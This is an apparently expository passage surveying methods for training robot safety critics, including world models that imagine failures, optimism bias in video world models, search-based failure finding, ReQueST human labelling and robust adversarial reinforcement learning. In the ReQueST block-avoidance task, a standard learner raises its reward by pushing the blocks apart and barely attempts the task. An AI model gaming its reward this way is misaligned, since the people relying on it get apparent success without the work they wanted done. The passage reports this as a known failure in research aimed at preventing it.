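To test the filter without a human in control, Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations of an expert lifting the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not worsen a second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

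The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of three M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. UNISafe, a later method, aims to detect when a world model is in situations not covered by its training data.

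The method avoids further real failures once the recordings are complete, because the critic learns which movements lead to spills by trying them inside the world model. But the world model and the classifier were trained on 150 deliberate spills, and Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training data must include some unsafe behaviour. Spilled sweets do little harm, but if even a few real failures are unacceptable, the method does not solve the original problem.

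*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues) uses imagined violations differently. Its world model also predicts the cost of each future state. Before each action, the algorithm imagines the next few steps of a reward-seeking policy and adds up their predicted costs. If the total exceeds a budget, a second policy, trained to keep costs low, chooses the action. Like SQRL's critic, this check concerns one particular policy, and it misses anything beyond the last imagined step.

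On simulated tasks in which a robot circles within a boundary, Nightmare Dreamer reduced safety violations to almost zero after 1 million training steps. The methods it was compared with trained for 10 million steps, but without a world model. Nightmare Dreamer learned to predict violations from those it committed during training, so it too needed failures to learn from.

### Can a model trained on successes predict failure?

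Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because failed attempts are rare or get filtered out. Researchers disagree about how well a world model trained on such data predicts failures.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, report encouraging results with Prophet, a world model that generates the next 20 frames of video from a starting image and the next 20 actions. They pretrained it on more than 31 million trajectories sampled from several robot datasets. For BRIDGE, a dataset of real robots handling household objects, they then fine-tuned it only on successful demonstrations. Prophet still generated realistic videos of failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

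The direct evidence for this claim is a set of example pictures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often Prophet shows a failure when the real robot would have failed. They also restricted the data to successes only when fine-tuning on BRIDGE. The pretraining data may have included failed attempts, and for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, they added trajectories from a trained policy, which probably included its mistakes.

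On BRIDGE, the movement in Prophet's videos matched real recordings more closely than the movement in videos from six other models. But those recordings were held-out demonstrations, so the result mostly reflects accuracy on actions that succeed.

Better evidence comes from training robot policies inside Prophet. The training method compares several imagined attempts at the same task, each judged a success or failure by a vision-language model. If every attempt looked successful, all would receive the same score and the policy would learn nothing. After this training, three policies' average success rates on a real robot rose by 25 to 30 percentage points. Prophet's videos must therefore separate good actions from bad ones at least some of the time.

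The human operators sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through a demonstration, and Prophet sometimes generated similar adjustments. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of how faithfully the model captures its data. But in a rollout for a safety critic, such an adjustment would be an error, because the object would move to a better position with nobody there to move it.

### Measuring optimism bias

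Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, set out to measure how often world models get failures wrong. They define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success:

OB = P(the predicted video shows success, given that the action really fails)

A value of 0 means the model never turns a failure into a success, and 1 means it always does. Yang and colleagues measure this by introducing an error into a successful sequence of actions while keeping the starting image the same. The robot may grip too weakly, let go too early, let the object slip while carrying it, make unsteady contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot its approach. They describe the error in words for models that take written instructions instead of motor commands.

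They attribute the bias to the way a model's prediction combines what usually happens in similar scenes with what the particular action implies. Suppose 95% of the training recordings for a scene end in success, and the action is ten times as likely to accompany a failure as a success. The combined odds of success are 0.95 × 1 to 0.05 × 10, or 1.9 to 1, so the model would predict success about two thirds of the time, even though the action is strong evidence of failure.

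In a pilot study, human annotators judged videos from four models. In the results table, the bias was 15.0% for the larger version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, and 23.3% for the smaller one. It was 35.7% for the video generator Happy Horse and 50.0% for Wan2.1, another video generator. However, the paper's text contradicts the table, giving Happy Horse's rate as 62.1% and describing Wan2.1's as lower. The pilot therefore supports the existence of the bias more than it supports a ranking of the models. After a larger evaluation of 12 model configurations with automated judges, Yang and colleagues concluded that the bias was pervasive and that realistic-looking video was a poor guide to whether a model followed the actions it was given.

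The measurement can make a model look more or less optimistic than it is. Yang and colleagues infer from basic physics that the altered actions would fail, without a real recording of each one. A slightly weak grip might still hold a light object, and the measurement would then count a correct prediction of success as optimism. A model can also score well because its videos are too garbled to show a recognisable success.

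The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can generate failures, while Yang and colleagues estimate how often models fail to do so. A model with an optimism bias of 35.7% would still not predict success in almost two thirds of failing cases, enough to supply convincing example pictures. The type of failure may matter too. When an arm stops short of its target, the failure follows from the commanded path, so a model that draws the arm correctly will show it. But whether an object slips from a weak grip depends on forces that images barely reveal.

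The frequency of these errors is crucial for a safety critic because the reachability equation takes the maximum over actions. Suppose the critic considers ten actions in a state where all of them lead to failure. If the model has a 15% chance of wrongly predicting success for each action, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action looks safe is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The critic would then probably rate the state as safe. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but even a modest optimism bias can cause many false-safe errors.

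### WorldGuide: putting failures back

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the same problem "success bias" and treat it by adding failures to the training data. Some come from simulators, where the researchers add noise to the controls, move objects to unexpected places or script mistakes such as closing the gripper before it is aligned. Others come from intermediate checkpoints, copies of a robot policy saved before its training was complete, which tend to fail in subtler ways, such as narrowly missing a grasp. For LIBERO, the mixture contained 2,000 successful and 2,000 failed trajectories.

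Liu and colleagues argue that showing a world model failures is not enough, because a small gap between gripper and object hardly changes the image even when it decides the outcome. They therefore use a vision-language model to mark the moment of each failure, then pair each successful segment with the most similar failed segment from around that moment in the same task. An additional loss, max(0, m − d), penalises the world model when the distance d between its predictions for the two segments is less than a margin m.

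The finished world model then helps train a robot policy. It predicts the outcome of the policy's actions, and the policy receives a penalty that grows with the distance between this outcome and a successful demonstration. The table shows the policy's success rate with different versions of the world model. RoboTwin and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks, and the randomised version of RoboTwin varies features such as lighting and clutter.

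| World model's training | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomised | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| With matched pairs added | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

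Adding failures raised the success rate by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and using matched pairs of successes and failures added another 0.6 to 2.7. When Liu and colleagues instead paired successes with random failures from the same task, the success rate on RoboTwin fell to 78.3%, below the result without any world model. They attribute this drop to the model learning differences in layout and progress between the random pairs instead of the cause of the failure.

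They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell failed episodes from successful ones using the world model's predictions. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. Matched pairs raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.87 for whole episodes and from 0.75 to 0.85 for moments close to the failure. Early in an episode, when a warning would help a safety critic most, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

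On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with seven for each of two rival policies, a difference small enough to be chance. The training data for this experiment included 300 demonstrations and 60 failed trajectories. Liu and colleagues discard the world model once the policy is trained, so their results don't show how well it would work as the basis for a safety critic. They also didn't measure the model's optimism bias on actions altered to fail.

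## How are failures found by search?

Running a competent agent repeatedly produces few failures, whether in the world, a simulator or a learned model. A search algorithm finds more by choosing the conditions instead of leaving them to chance. It can choose the starting state, disturbances such as gusts of wind or another driver's swerve, or the agent's actions. The aim is to make a given agent fail in as few trials as possible.

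### Why random testing is slow

If an agent fails on average once in every 100,000 episodes, it takes about 10 million random episodes to collect 100 failures. After 100,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the agent hasn't failed at all, and after 300,000 the chance is still 5%.

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. After about 275,000 training episodes each, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Finding one fall by random testing would take 77 hours on average, so finding 100 would take about 320 days. Testing this agent for as many episodes as it had trained would leave an 8% chance of seeing no fall.

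### Failure predictors trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues used a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. Their search draws a large batch of random starting conditions, scores them all with the predictor and runs the agent only from the one with the highest score. If the agent doesn't fail, the search draws a new batch. This saves time because scoring a starting condition is much faster than running an episode. The predictor is itself a simple safety critic for a particular policy, but it scores only the start of an episode.

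The predictor also needs failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took them from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed far more often during training. Training had already produced these episodes, so collecting them required no extra runs. The predictor's input includes how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, so it can distinguish weak versions from strong ones.

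A predictor can be useful even if it badly overestimates the final agent's failure rate, because the search uses only the predictor's ranking. Suppose an early version of the agent falls 20% of the time from one pose and 2% of the time from another, and the final version falls 1,000 times less often from both, at rates of 0.02% and 0.002%. A predictor that still gives 20% and 2% is wrong about both rates but ranks the poses correctly.

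Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoids and on simulated racing cars, which failed if they hit a wall. The starting condition was a standing pose for the humanoids and the shape of the track for the cars. The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

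| Task | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Failure predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no gain | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing on the driving task and 61 times faster on the humanoid task.

The method depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. For example, a humanoid might first fall from wide stances, then learn a recovery step that prevents those falls but trips it when its feet are close together. A predictor trained on the early falls would keep sending the search to wide stances. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient in such cases but report no experiment in which it fails this way. In their replay test, one of the five humanoids no longer fell from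 any of the starting poses that had caused falls during training, although it still fell from others. The predictor worked for all five, so it had learned something more general than a list of bad poses.

The humanoid experiment also shows why a critic's labels need care. Uesato and colleagues took the starting poses from recordings of another trained agent staying upright, to ensure that standing was possible from each pose. A fall therefore shows a weakness in the agent's policy, not an unrecoverable starting pose. The agent crosses the hazard boundary somewhere between the start and the fall, but the search doesn't show where.

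### Likely failures and worst-case failures

A search that also controls disturbances can make almost any system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. The second driver can't avoid this collision, so finding it does little to improve the driver. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

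maximise p(x₀|s₀) · p(x₁|s₁) · … · p(x_T|s_T), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

Here x is the disturbance at each step and p(x|s) is its probability in state s, taken from a model of the environment. A reinforcement learner chooses the disturbances, while the system under test stays fixed. At each step the learner receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely sequence of disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the learner also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failures.

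Many other search methods look for the failure with the lowest robustness, which roughly means the most severe violation. The two aims can lead to very different crashes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m from a wall, when its driver brakes fully. The car normally slows at 5 m/s² and stops with 2 m to spare. In each half-second step, there is a 20% chance that the brakes are weak and slow the car at only 4 m/s², and a 1 in 100,000 chance that they don't work at all.

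The most likely crash happens when the brakes are weak for three steps and normal in the fourth. The car touches the wall at 1 m/s, and the probability of this sequence is 0.2³ × 0.8, or 0.64%. The worst crash happens when the brakes don't work at all for three steps. The car then hits the wall at 10 m/s, but the probability is one in a million billion. Adaptive stress testing would return the first crash, and a search for the most severe violation would return the second.

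The choice also affects what a critic learns. In this example, the total chance of a crash from 12 m is about 0.8%, but a critic that estimates probabilities would learn that a crash is almost certain if it trained only on the disturbances found by the search. To avoid this, researchers can give each transition a weight that reflects how likely its disturbance is in reality. A critic that must guarantee safety against every possible disturbance doesn't need this correction, because it should treat 12 m as unsafe even though a crash is unlikely.

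Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more trials on the branches that have scored well. The prototypes were compiled programs that didn't expose their internal state, so the search selected seeds for the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to return to earlier points in a simulation.

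The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system told all the aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew this could happen, because the aircraft coordinate only in pairs.

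Other failures were less realistic. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues note that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator leaves out. A critic trained on these encounters would therefore overestimate the danger of aircraft passing at different heights.

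Later work changed both the search and its reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently. The original reward does not distinguish failures by severity, but the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) depends on both severity and likelihood.

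### Searching for the critic's own mistakes

The searches described so far look for an agent's failures, many of which a critic may already predict correctly. Counterexample-guided training instead looks for states where the critic is wrong. It alternates between training the critic and running a falsifier, the procedure that searches for these states. Each state it finds goes into the training data with the correct label, and the cycle repeats until the falsifier finds no more errors within its search budget.

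Suppose the true hazard boundary for a car travelling at 10 m/s is 10 m from the wall, but the critic places it at 8 m. The falsifier looks for states that the critic rates as safe but from which the car crashes, and finds one at 9 m. After retraining, the critic may place the boundary at 9.5 m, and the falsifier then finds a crash from 9.7 m. Each round brings the critic's boundary closer to the true one. Random examples would mostly come from distances where the critic is already right.

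False-unsafe errors are easier to prove than false-safe ones. If the critic rates a state as unsafe and the falsifier finds one sequence of actions that avoids failure, the critic is wrong. But a crash from a state rated safe shows only that one sequence of actions fails. To prove that failure is unavoidable, the falsifier must rule out every alternative. This is simple for a car whose only control is the brake but hard for a humanoid with 21 joints. A falsifier that tries only a few actions will label some avoidable failures as unavoidable and make the critic too cautious.

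Uesato and colleagues note that the failures found by their search could also be used to train an agent. They tried a simple version with their driving agent, training it on harder tracks with sharper turns, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold. However, they chose these tracks by hand, and the training improved the driving policy, not a critic.

### ReQueST and its four kinds of query

Counterexample-guided training needs a reliable source of labels. A simulator can detect a collision, but some hazards are easy for people to recognise and hard to define in a program. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) for such cases. The method generates hypothetical trajectories for a person to judge, so the agent doesn't need to visit a dangerous state to get a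 label for it.

ReQueST first trains a generative model on recordings of random behaviour. The model learns which starting states are likely and how actions change them. An optimiser then constructs a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model and J(τ), the acquisition function, measures how useful a label for it would be. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a small one lets the optimiser construct strange situations if they are informative.

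The person labels each transition in the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction determines the reward. In one task, the reward was 1 for a good transition, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one, so a transition predicted to have an 80% chance of being neutral and a 20% chance of being unsafe received −2. ReQueST uses four acquisition functions in each round and repeats the cycle until the person is satisfied with the reward model.

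| What the query maximises | How ReQueST measures it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Average divergence of each network's prediction from the group's average | Get labels where the networks disagree |
| Predicted reward | Sum of predicted rewards | Find bad behaviour that the model rates as good |
| Negative predicted reward | The same sum with its sign reversed | Add unsafe states and check the model's idea of danger |
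| Novelty | Distance from trajectories already labelled | Cover unfamiliar behaviour |

The uncertainty measure depends on how much the networks disagree, not on how unsure each one is. Suppose two networks give a transition a 90% chance of being unsafe and two give it 10%. The average is 50%, and each network's Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is 0.37. If all four networks give 50%, the divergence is zero.

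Queries that maximise predicted reward expose a reward model's errors, much as a falsifier exposes failures. In one navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The initial demonstrations ended at the goal, and the reward model trained on them wrongly predicted high reward for continuing past it in the same direction. The first reward-maximising queries were therefore far beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it.

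ReQueST's reward model scores only the current transition, so it isn't a full safety critic. It resembles the failure classifier in Nakamura and colleagues' Latent Safety Filter. In ReQueST, a planner looks ahead by simulating possible futures and choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward. A safety critic could learn to predict failure from the same labels through the Bellman update.

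### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that always gave the correct label. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner, far from the trap, but was tested from the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could get labels only for real trajectories from the training environment, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time.

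This result is a limited test of imagined failures because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them. They also set λ to zero and let each query place the agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap. The experiment shows the value of labels from places the agent hasn't visited, but not whether a learned model could generate such places accurately. Without the change in starting position, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

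A car racing game was a harder test because ReQueST had to learn the game's dynamics from images. ReQueST earned more reward than the methods that used only real trajectories, which rarely left the road and so contained few examples of unsafe driving. Removing the queries that minimised predicted reward reduced performance the most, because those queries showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible.

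In this game, realistic queries worked best. Unconstrained optimisation produced images that a person couldn't interpret, so Reddy and colleagues started each query from a real image and required every later image to follow from the learned dynamics. A critic would benefit from the same restriction, since it also learns from transitions between states.

The initial random exploration can also visit unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that researchers could reduce the unsafe exploration needed per task by reusing the generative model across many tasks, or avoid it by training on safe demonstrations from experts.

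### ReQueST with human labellers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations and labels from humans. Their agent had a first-person view of a simulated arena, which stood in for the real world. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena as thoroughly as they could without falling. Their 15,000 recordings were used to train a dynamics model to predict future images. Labelling took ten more hours. Contractors watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 as soon as it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For another 200, the actions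 were adjusted step by step to maximise or minimise the reward predicted by the reward model.

During training, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learner, and all of ReQueST's falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Even in the best case, the standard learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The standard learner then ate all three apples, while ReQueST's agent ate two on average.

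Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model and collected new labels for its clips. The final agent was about as safe as before. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that people can teach an agent about a hazard without any recorded failures. The method worked because the contractors labelled the approach to the edge as bad, so the model didn't have to predict the fall itself. PROCO similarly relies on a cost function that counts near misses as failures.

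Some situations change from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot opening its gripper while holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. They suggest training the dynamics model on a plastic cup, in the hope that it generalises to porcelain.

In a second version of the task, the agent had to avoid touching two blocks. The environment encoded rewards in the distance between the blocks, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. The standard learner did this and barely attempted the task. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although its agent still touched the blocks, especially in small arenas where they were hard to avoid.

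The quality of the generated video limited the results. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long clips could turn into a jumble of colours. The contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when they couldn't tell what was happening. This is reasonable for random blur, but if a model produces its worst images near failures, where it has little data, the labels will mark dangerous moments as neutral. A critic trained on them would then make false-safe errors.

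Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels poorly predicted the agent's performance. They therefore chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real application. Their count of falls during training doesn't include falls from these runs.

### Many copies of one failure

An efficient search can return the same failure many times. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the true failure probabilities are known, the fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the single worst starting condition. This is ideal for finding one failure but bad for training a critic, which must learn the whole hazard boundary.

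Lee and colleagues' results show how such repetition arises. They searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, did not. The search kept the ten best sequences from each encounter and found 28 near collisions, but these came from only ten encounters. A search for cases where TCAS failed but ACAS X did not found 39 near collisions from 22 encounters. Counting distinct encounters therefore measures variety better than counting failures, though different encounters can still lead to the same kind of failure.

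A critic trained on such data may be accurate along one part of the hazard boundary and unreliable elsewhere, and the usual accuracy test may not reveal this. Suppose a search returns 1,000 failures, of which 950 are variants of one type, and researchers set aside a random fifth for testing. A critic that recognises only the common type will still detect about 95% of the test failures. Assigning all failures from the same starting point to either the training set or the test set prevents near-copies from appearing in both, but the test will still miss types the search never found.

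One remedy is to make the search less selective. To estimate failure rates, Uesato and colleagues sample starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 4% is rated 400 times as risky as one at 0.01%, but the sampler accepts it only 20 times as often. Their estimates became reliable with far fewer episodes than random testing needed, which suggests that the sampler wasn't missing any common type of failure. This sampler is probably better for training a critic than their faster search for a single failure.

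Rewarding novelty directly is less reliable. When Reddy and colleagues applied ReQueST to handwritten digits, the novelty queries were far from earlier examples by the method's distance measure, but many looked like the same few digits. The queries helped learning at first but slowed it later. A search for new failures could go wrong in the same way, by changing the colour of the wall a car hits instead of how the car hits it.

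Two of the 2026 methods described earlier build variety into the data source instead. WorldGuide mixes scripted mistakes with failures from partly trained policies, which Uesato and colleagues also used for their predictor. PROCO's rollouts start from randomly chosen recorded states, so its imagined failures can occur wherever the recordings come close to danger. But WorldGuide's scripts contain only the mistakes their designers thought of, and PROCO can't reach hazards that no recording comes near.

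## What does a trained disturbance agent add?

A search against a fixed agent ends once it has found that agent's failures. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a disturbance agent, or opponent, trains alongside the agent it attacks. When the attacked agent learns to withstand one disturbance, the opponent has an incentive to find another. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) developed the method to produce sturdier policies, not safety critics.

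The idea behind training a disturbance agent is that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, a walking robot is affected much as if something pushed back against its feet. A policy that can withstand many kinds of push may therefore also cope with friction or mass that the simulator got wrong, without anyone having to list all the simulator's errors.

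### How the game works

At each step, both learners observe the state s. The agent chooses an action a and the opponent chooses a force w. The agent receives the reward r(s,a,w) and the opponent receives −r(s,a,w), so one learner's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. The agent's policy π and the opponent's policy μ together aim at

max over π of min over μ of E[r(s₀,a₀,w₀) + r(s₁,a₁,w₁) + …]

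Training alternates between the agent and the opponent. First the opponent's policy stays fixed while the agent trains against it for several updates. Then the agent's policy stays fixed while the opponent learns to lower the agent's reward. The cycle repeats until neither policy changes much.

The designer decides where the opponent may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues let it push the middle of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, and the torso and feet of a simulated cheetah. The opponent can apply forces that the agent can't, and can use them to target the agent's weak points directly.

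The trained opponents adapted these forces to the state of the system. When the cart was moving fast and the pendulum was upright, the opponent pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to stay underneath, which could take it off the end of its track. A push in the other direction would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down. With the hopper, the opponent pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air and upward while it was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

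### The 2017 locomotion experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the same learning algorithm trained without an opponent. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method, tested without disturbance.

| Task | Without opponent | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
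| Cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy scored about 7% higher on the cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, and almost the same on the other tasks. RARL's average over all 50 policies was higher on all four moving robots, so its main advantage in these tests was that fewer training runs turned out badly.

Pinto and colleagues trained the policies with one standard mass and friction, then tested their robustness in simulation by varying the mass of the torso or pendulum, the friction, or both. RARL's policies kept more of their reward, and the difference was large for most combinations of mass and friction. The paper shows these results only as graphs. RARL's policies also did better against a newly trained opponent, although this opponent was similar to the ones they had trained against.

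The comparison policies in these experiments had trained without any disturbance, so the results don't show whether a learned opponent is better than random pushes.

### What a safety critic can take from the game

RARL produces a policy, an opponent and records of the states the agent reached while the opponent disturbed it. It usually also produces a value function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) explains that the agent and opponent compete over the agent's total reward, so this value function isn't a safety critic.

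A state can have a high value even if it leads to failure. Suppose a running robot earns 5 points per step but will fall after 100 steps, while a slower one earns 2 points per step and never falls. With a discount of 0.99, the first robot's discounted return is about 317 points and the second's is 200, so the value function ranks the state that leads to a fall higher. It would rank states by safety only if the game's payoff were based solely on failure.

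The records are more useful because each one contains a state, an action, a force and the next state, so a rule that recognises falls can label them for a separate critic. They also contain failures that a competent agent would rarely have without the opponent. But an opponent trained to lower the agent's reward may learn to slow a robot because that is easier than toppling it, and then the records contain few failures. As with disturbances found by search, the records overstate the ordinary risk of falling, so a critic that estimates probabilities needs the same correction.

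### When the updates do not settle

Alternating updates can fail even in very simple systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL's stability and convergence in linear-quadratic systems in a 2020 case study, which *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) cites. In these systems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and the costs are squares of these quantities.

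A one-dimensional example shows how the problem can arise. Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path. At each step, the controller halves this distance and the opponent adds a push w, so the next distance is 0.5x + w. The opponent's reward per step is x² − 2w², which rises with the robot's error and falls with the force used. Under a constant push, the distance settles at 2w, so the reward is 4w² − 2w² = 2w² per step. Doubling the push quadruples the reward, so the reward has no upper limit, and every update to the opponent makes it push harder.

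If the controller instead removes 80% of the distance at each step, the distance settles at 1.25w. The opponent then loses about 0.44w² per step and does best not to push. Both controllers return the robot to its path when nobody pushes, so a test without the opponent wouldn't reveal the problem. Training can also turn the good controller into the bad one. If the score penalizes the energy used for steering and the opponent is pushing weakly, the agent can improve its score by correcting less.

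One remedy is to have one learner anticipate the other's response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) takes this idea from Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how the follower will respond. In the example, a controller that did this would avoid halving the distance, because the opponent would respond by pushing ever harder. The method also restrains the opponent and adjusts how much during training, so the task gets harder gradually. It outperformed the robust and non-robust methods it was compared with on two tasks.

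### When the opponent is too strong

In RARL, the designer limits the opponent's force but does not penalize the opponent for using it. Pinto and colleagues warned that a high limit makes learning unstable. In the extreme case, the opponent can always prevent the agent from doing its task, so the agent learns nothing useful.

The limit on the opponent's force also determines where the hazard boundary lies. The braking car slows by 5 m/s² and stops from 10 m/s within 10 m. If the opponent can push it forward with an acceleration of 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m. At 4 m/s² it grows to 50 m, and at 5 m/s² the car never stops. Braking and not braking then both end in a crash, so the driving agent has little reason to brake. A critic trained on this data would predict a crash on every approach to the wall, however far away the car was.

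Even a reasonable limit may not be enough. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that the opponent can learn faster than the agent and then overwhelm it. Designers respond by giving the agent a head start or extra practice. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, lists the settings used for RARL. For three walking and hopping robots, the force limit was 5 newtons and both learners received equal numbers of updates from the start. For a racing game played from images, one version needed a warm-up of 300,000 steps out of 2 million, five rounds of agent updates for each round of opponent updates, and a 50% chance of no force. A second version, with a different learning algorithm, used a warm-up of 40,000 steps and two rounds of agent updates for each opponent round. The right settings thus depend on both the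 task and the learner, and finding them takes extra work.

Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), trains the opponent to maximise the agent's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated square of the force. Pushing 10% harder raises the squared force by 21%, so it increases the ratio only if the agent's cost rises by more than 21%. The agent's goal stays the same, and nobody has to set a penalty on force.

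Action-robust methods let the opponent act only through the agent's motors. In one version, the opponent's action has a small probability of replacing the agent's. In the other, the system carries out a weighted mixture of the two actions, so with a weight of 0.1 the opponent contributes at most a tenth of the command. Lee and Lee consider these methods better suited to unreliable motors than to lasting changes in how a system moves. In their tests on a single pendulum without disturbance, the replacement version had an average cost of 4.24 and the mixture version 8.17, compared with 0.61 for an agent trained without an opponent.

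A curriculum makes the opponent weak at first and stronger later. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), Reddi and colleagues do this without changing the force limit. They reward the opponent for randomness as well as for harm, and a number called the temperature sets how much randomness counts. Suppose the opponent has two possible pushes, one that does one unit of harm and one that does none. It chooses the harmful push 52% of the time at a temperature of 10, 73% of the time at 1, and almost always at 0.1. The temperature starts very high, so that the opponent acts at random and the agent can learn the basic task, and is then lowered. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to avoiding moving obstacles.

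### When the opponent has only one attack

An opponent of moderate strength can still teach the agent too little. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an opponent controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. Without the wind it still leans, and it may fall. If the opponent switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south and loses what it had learned.

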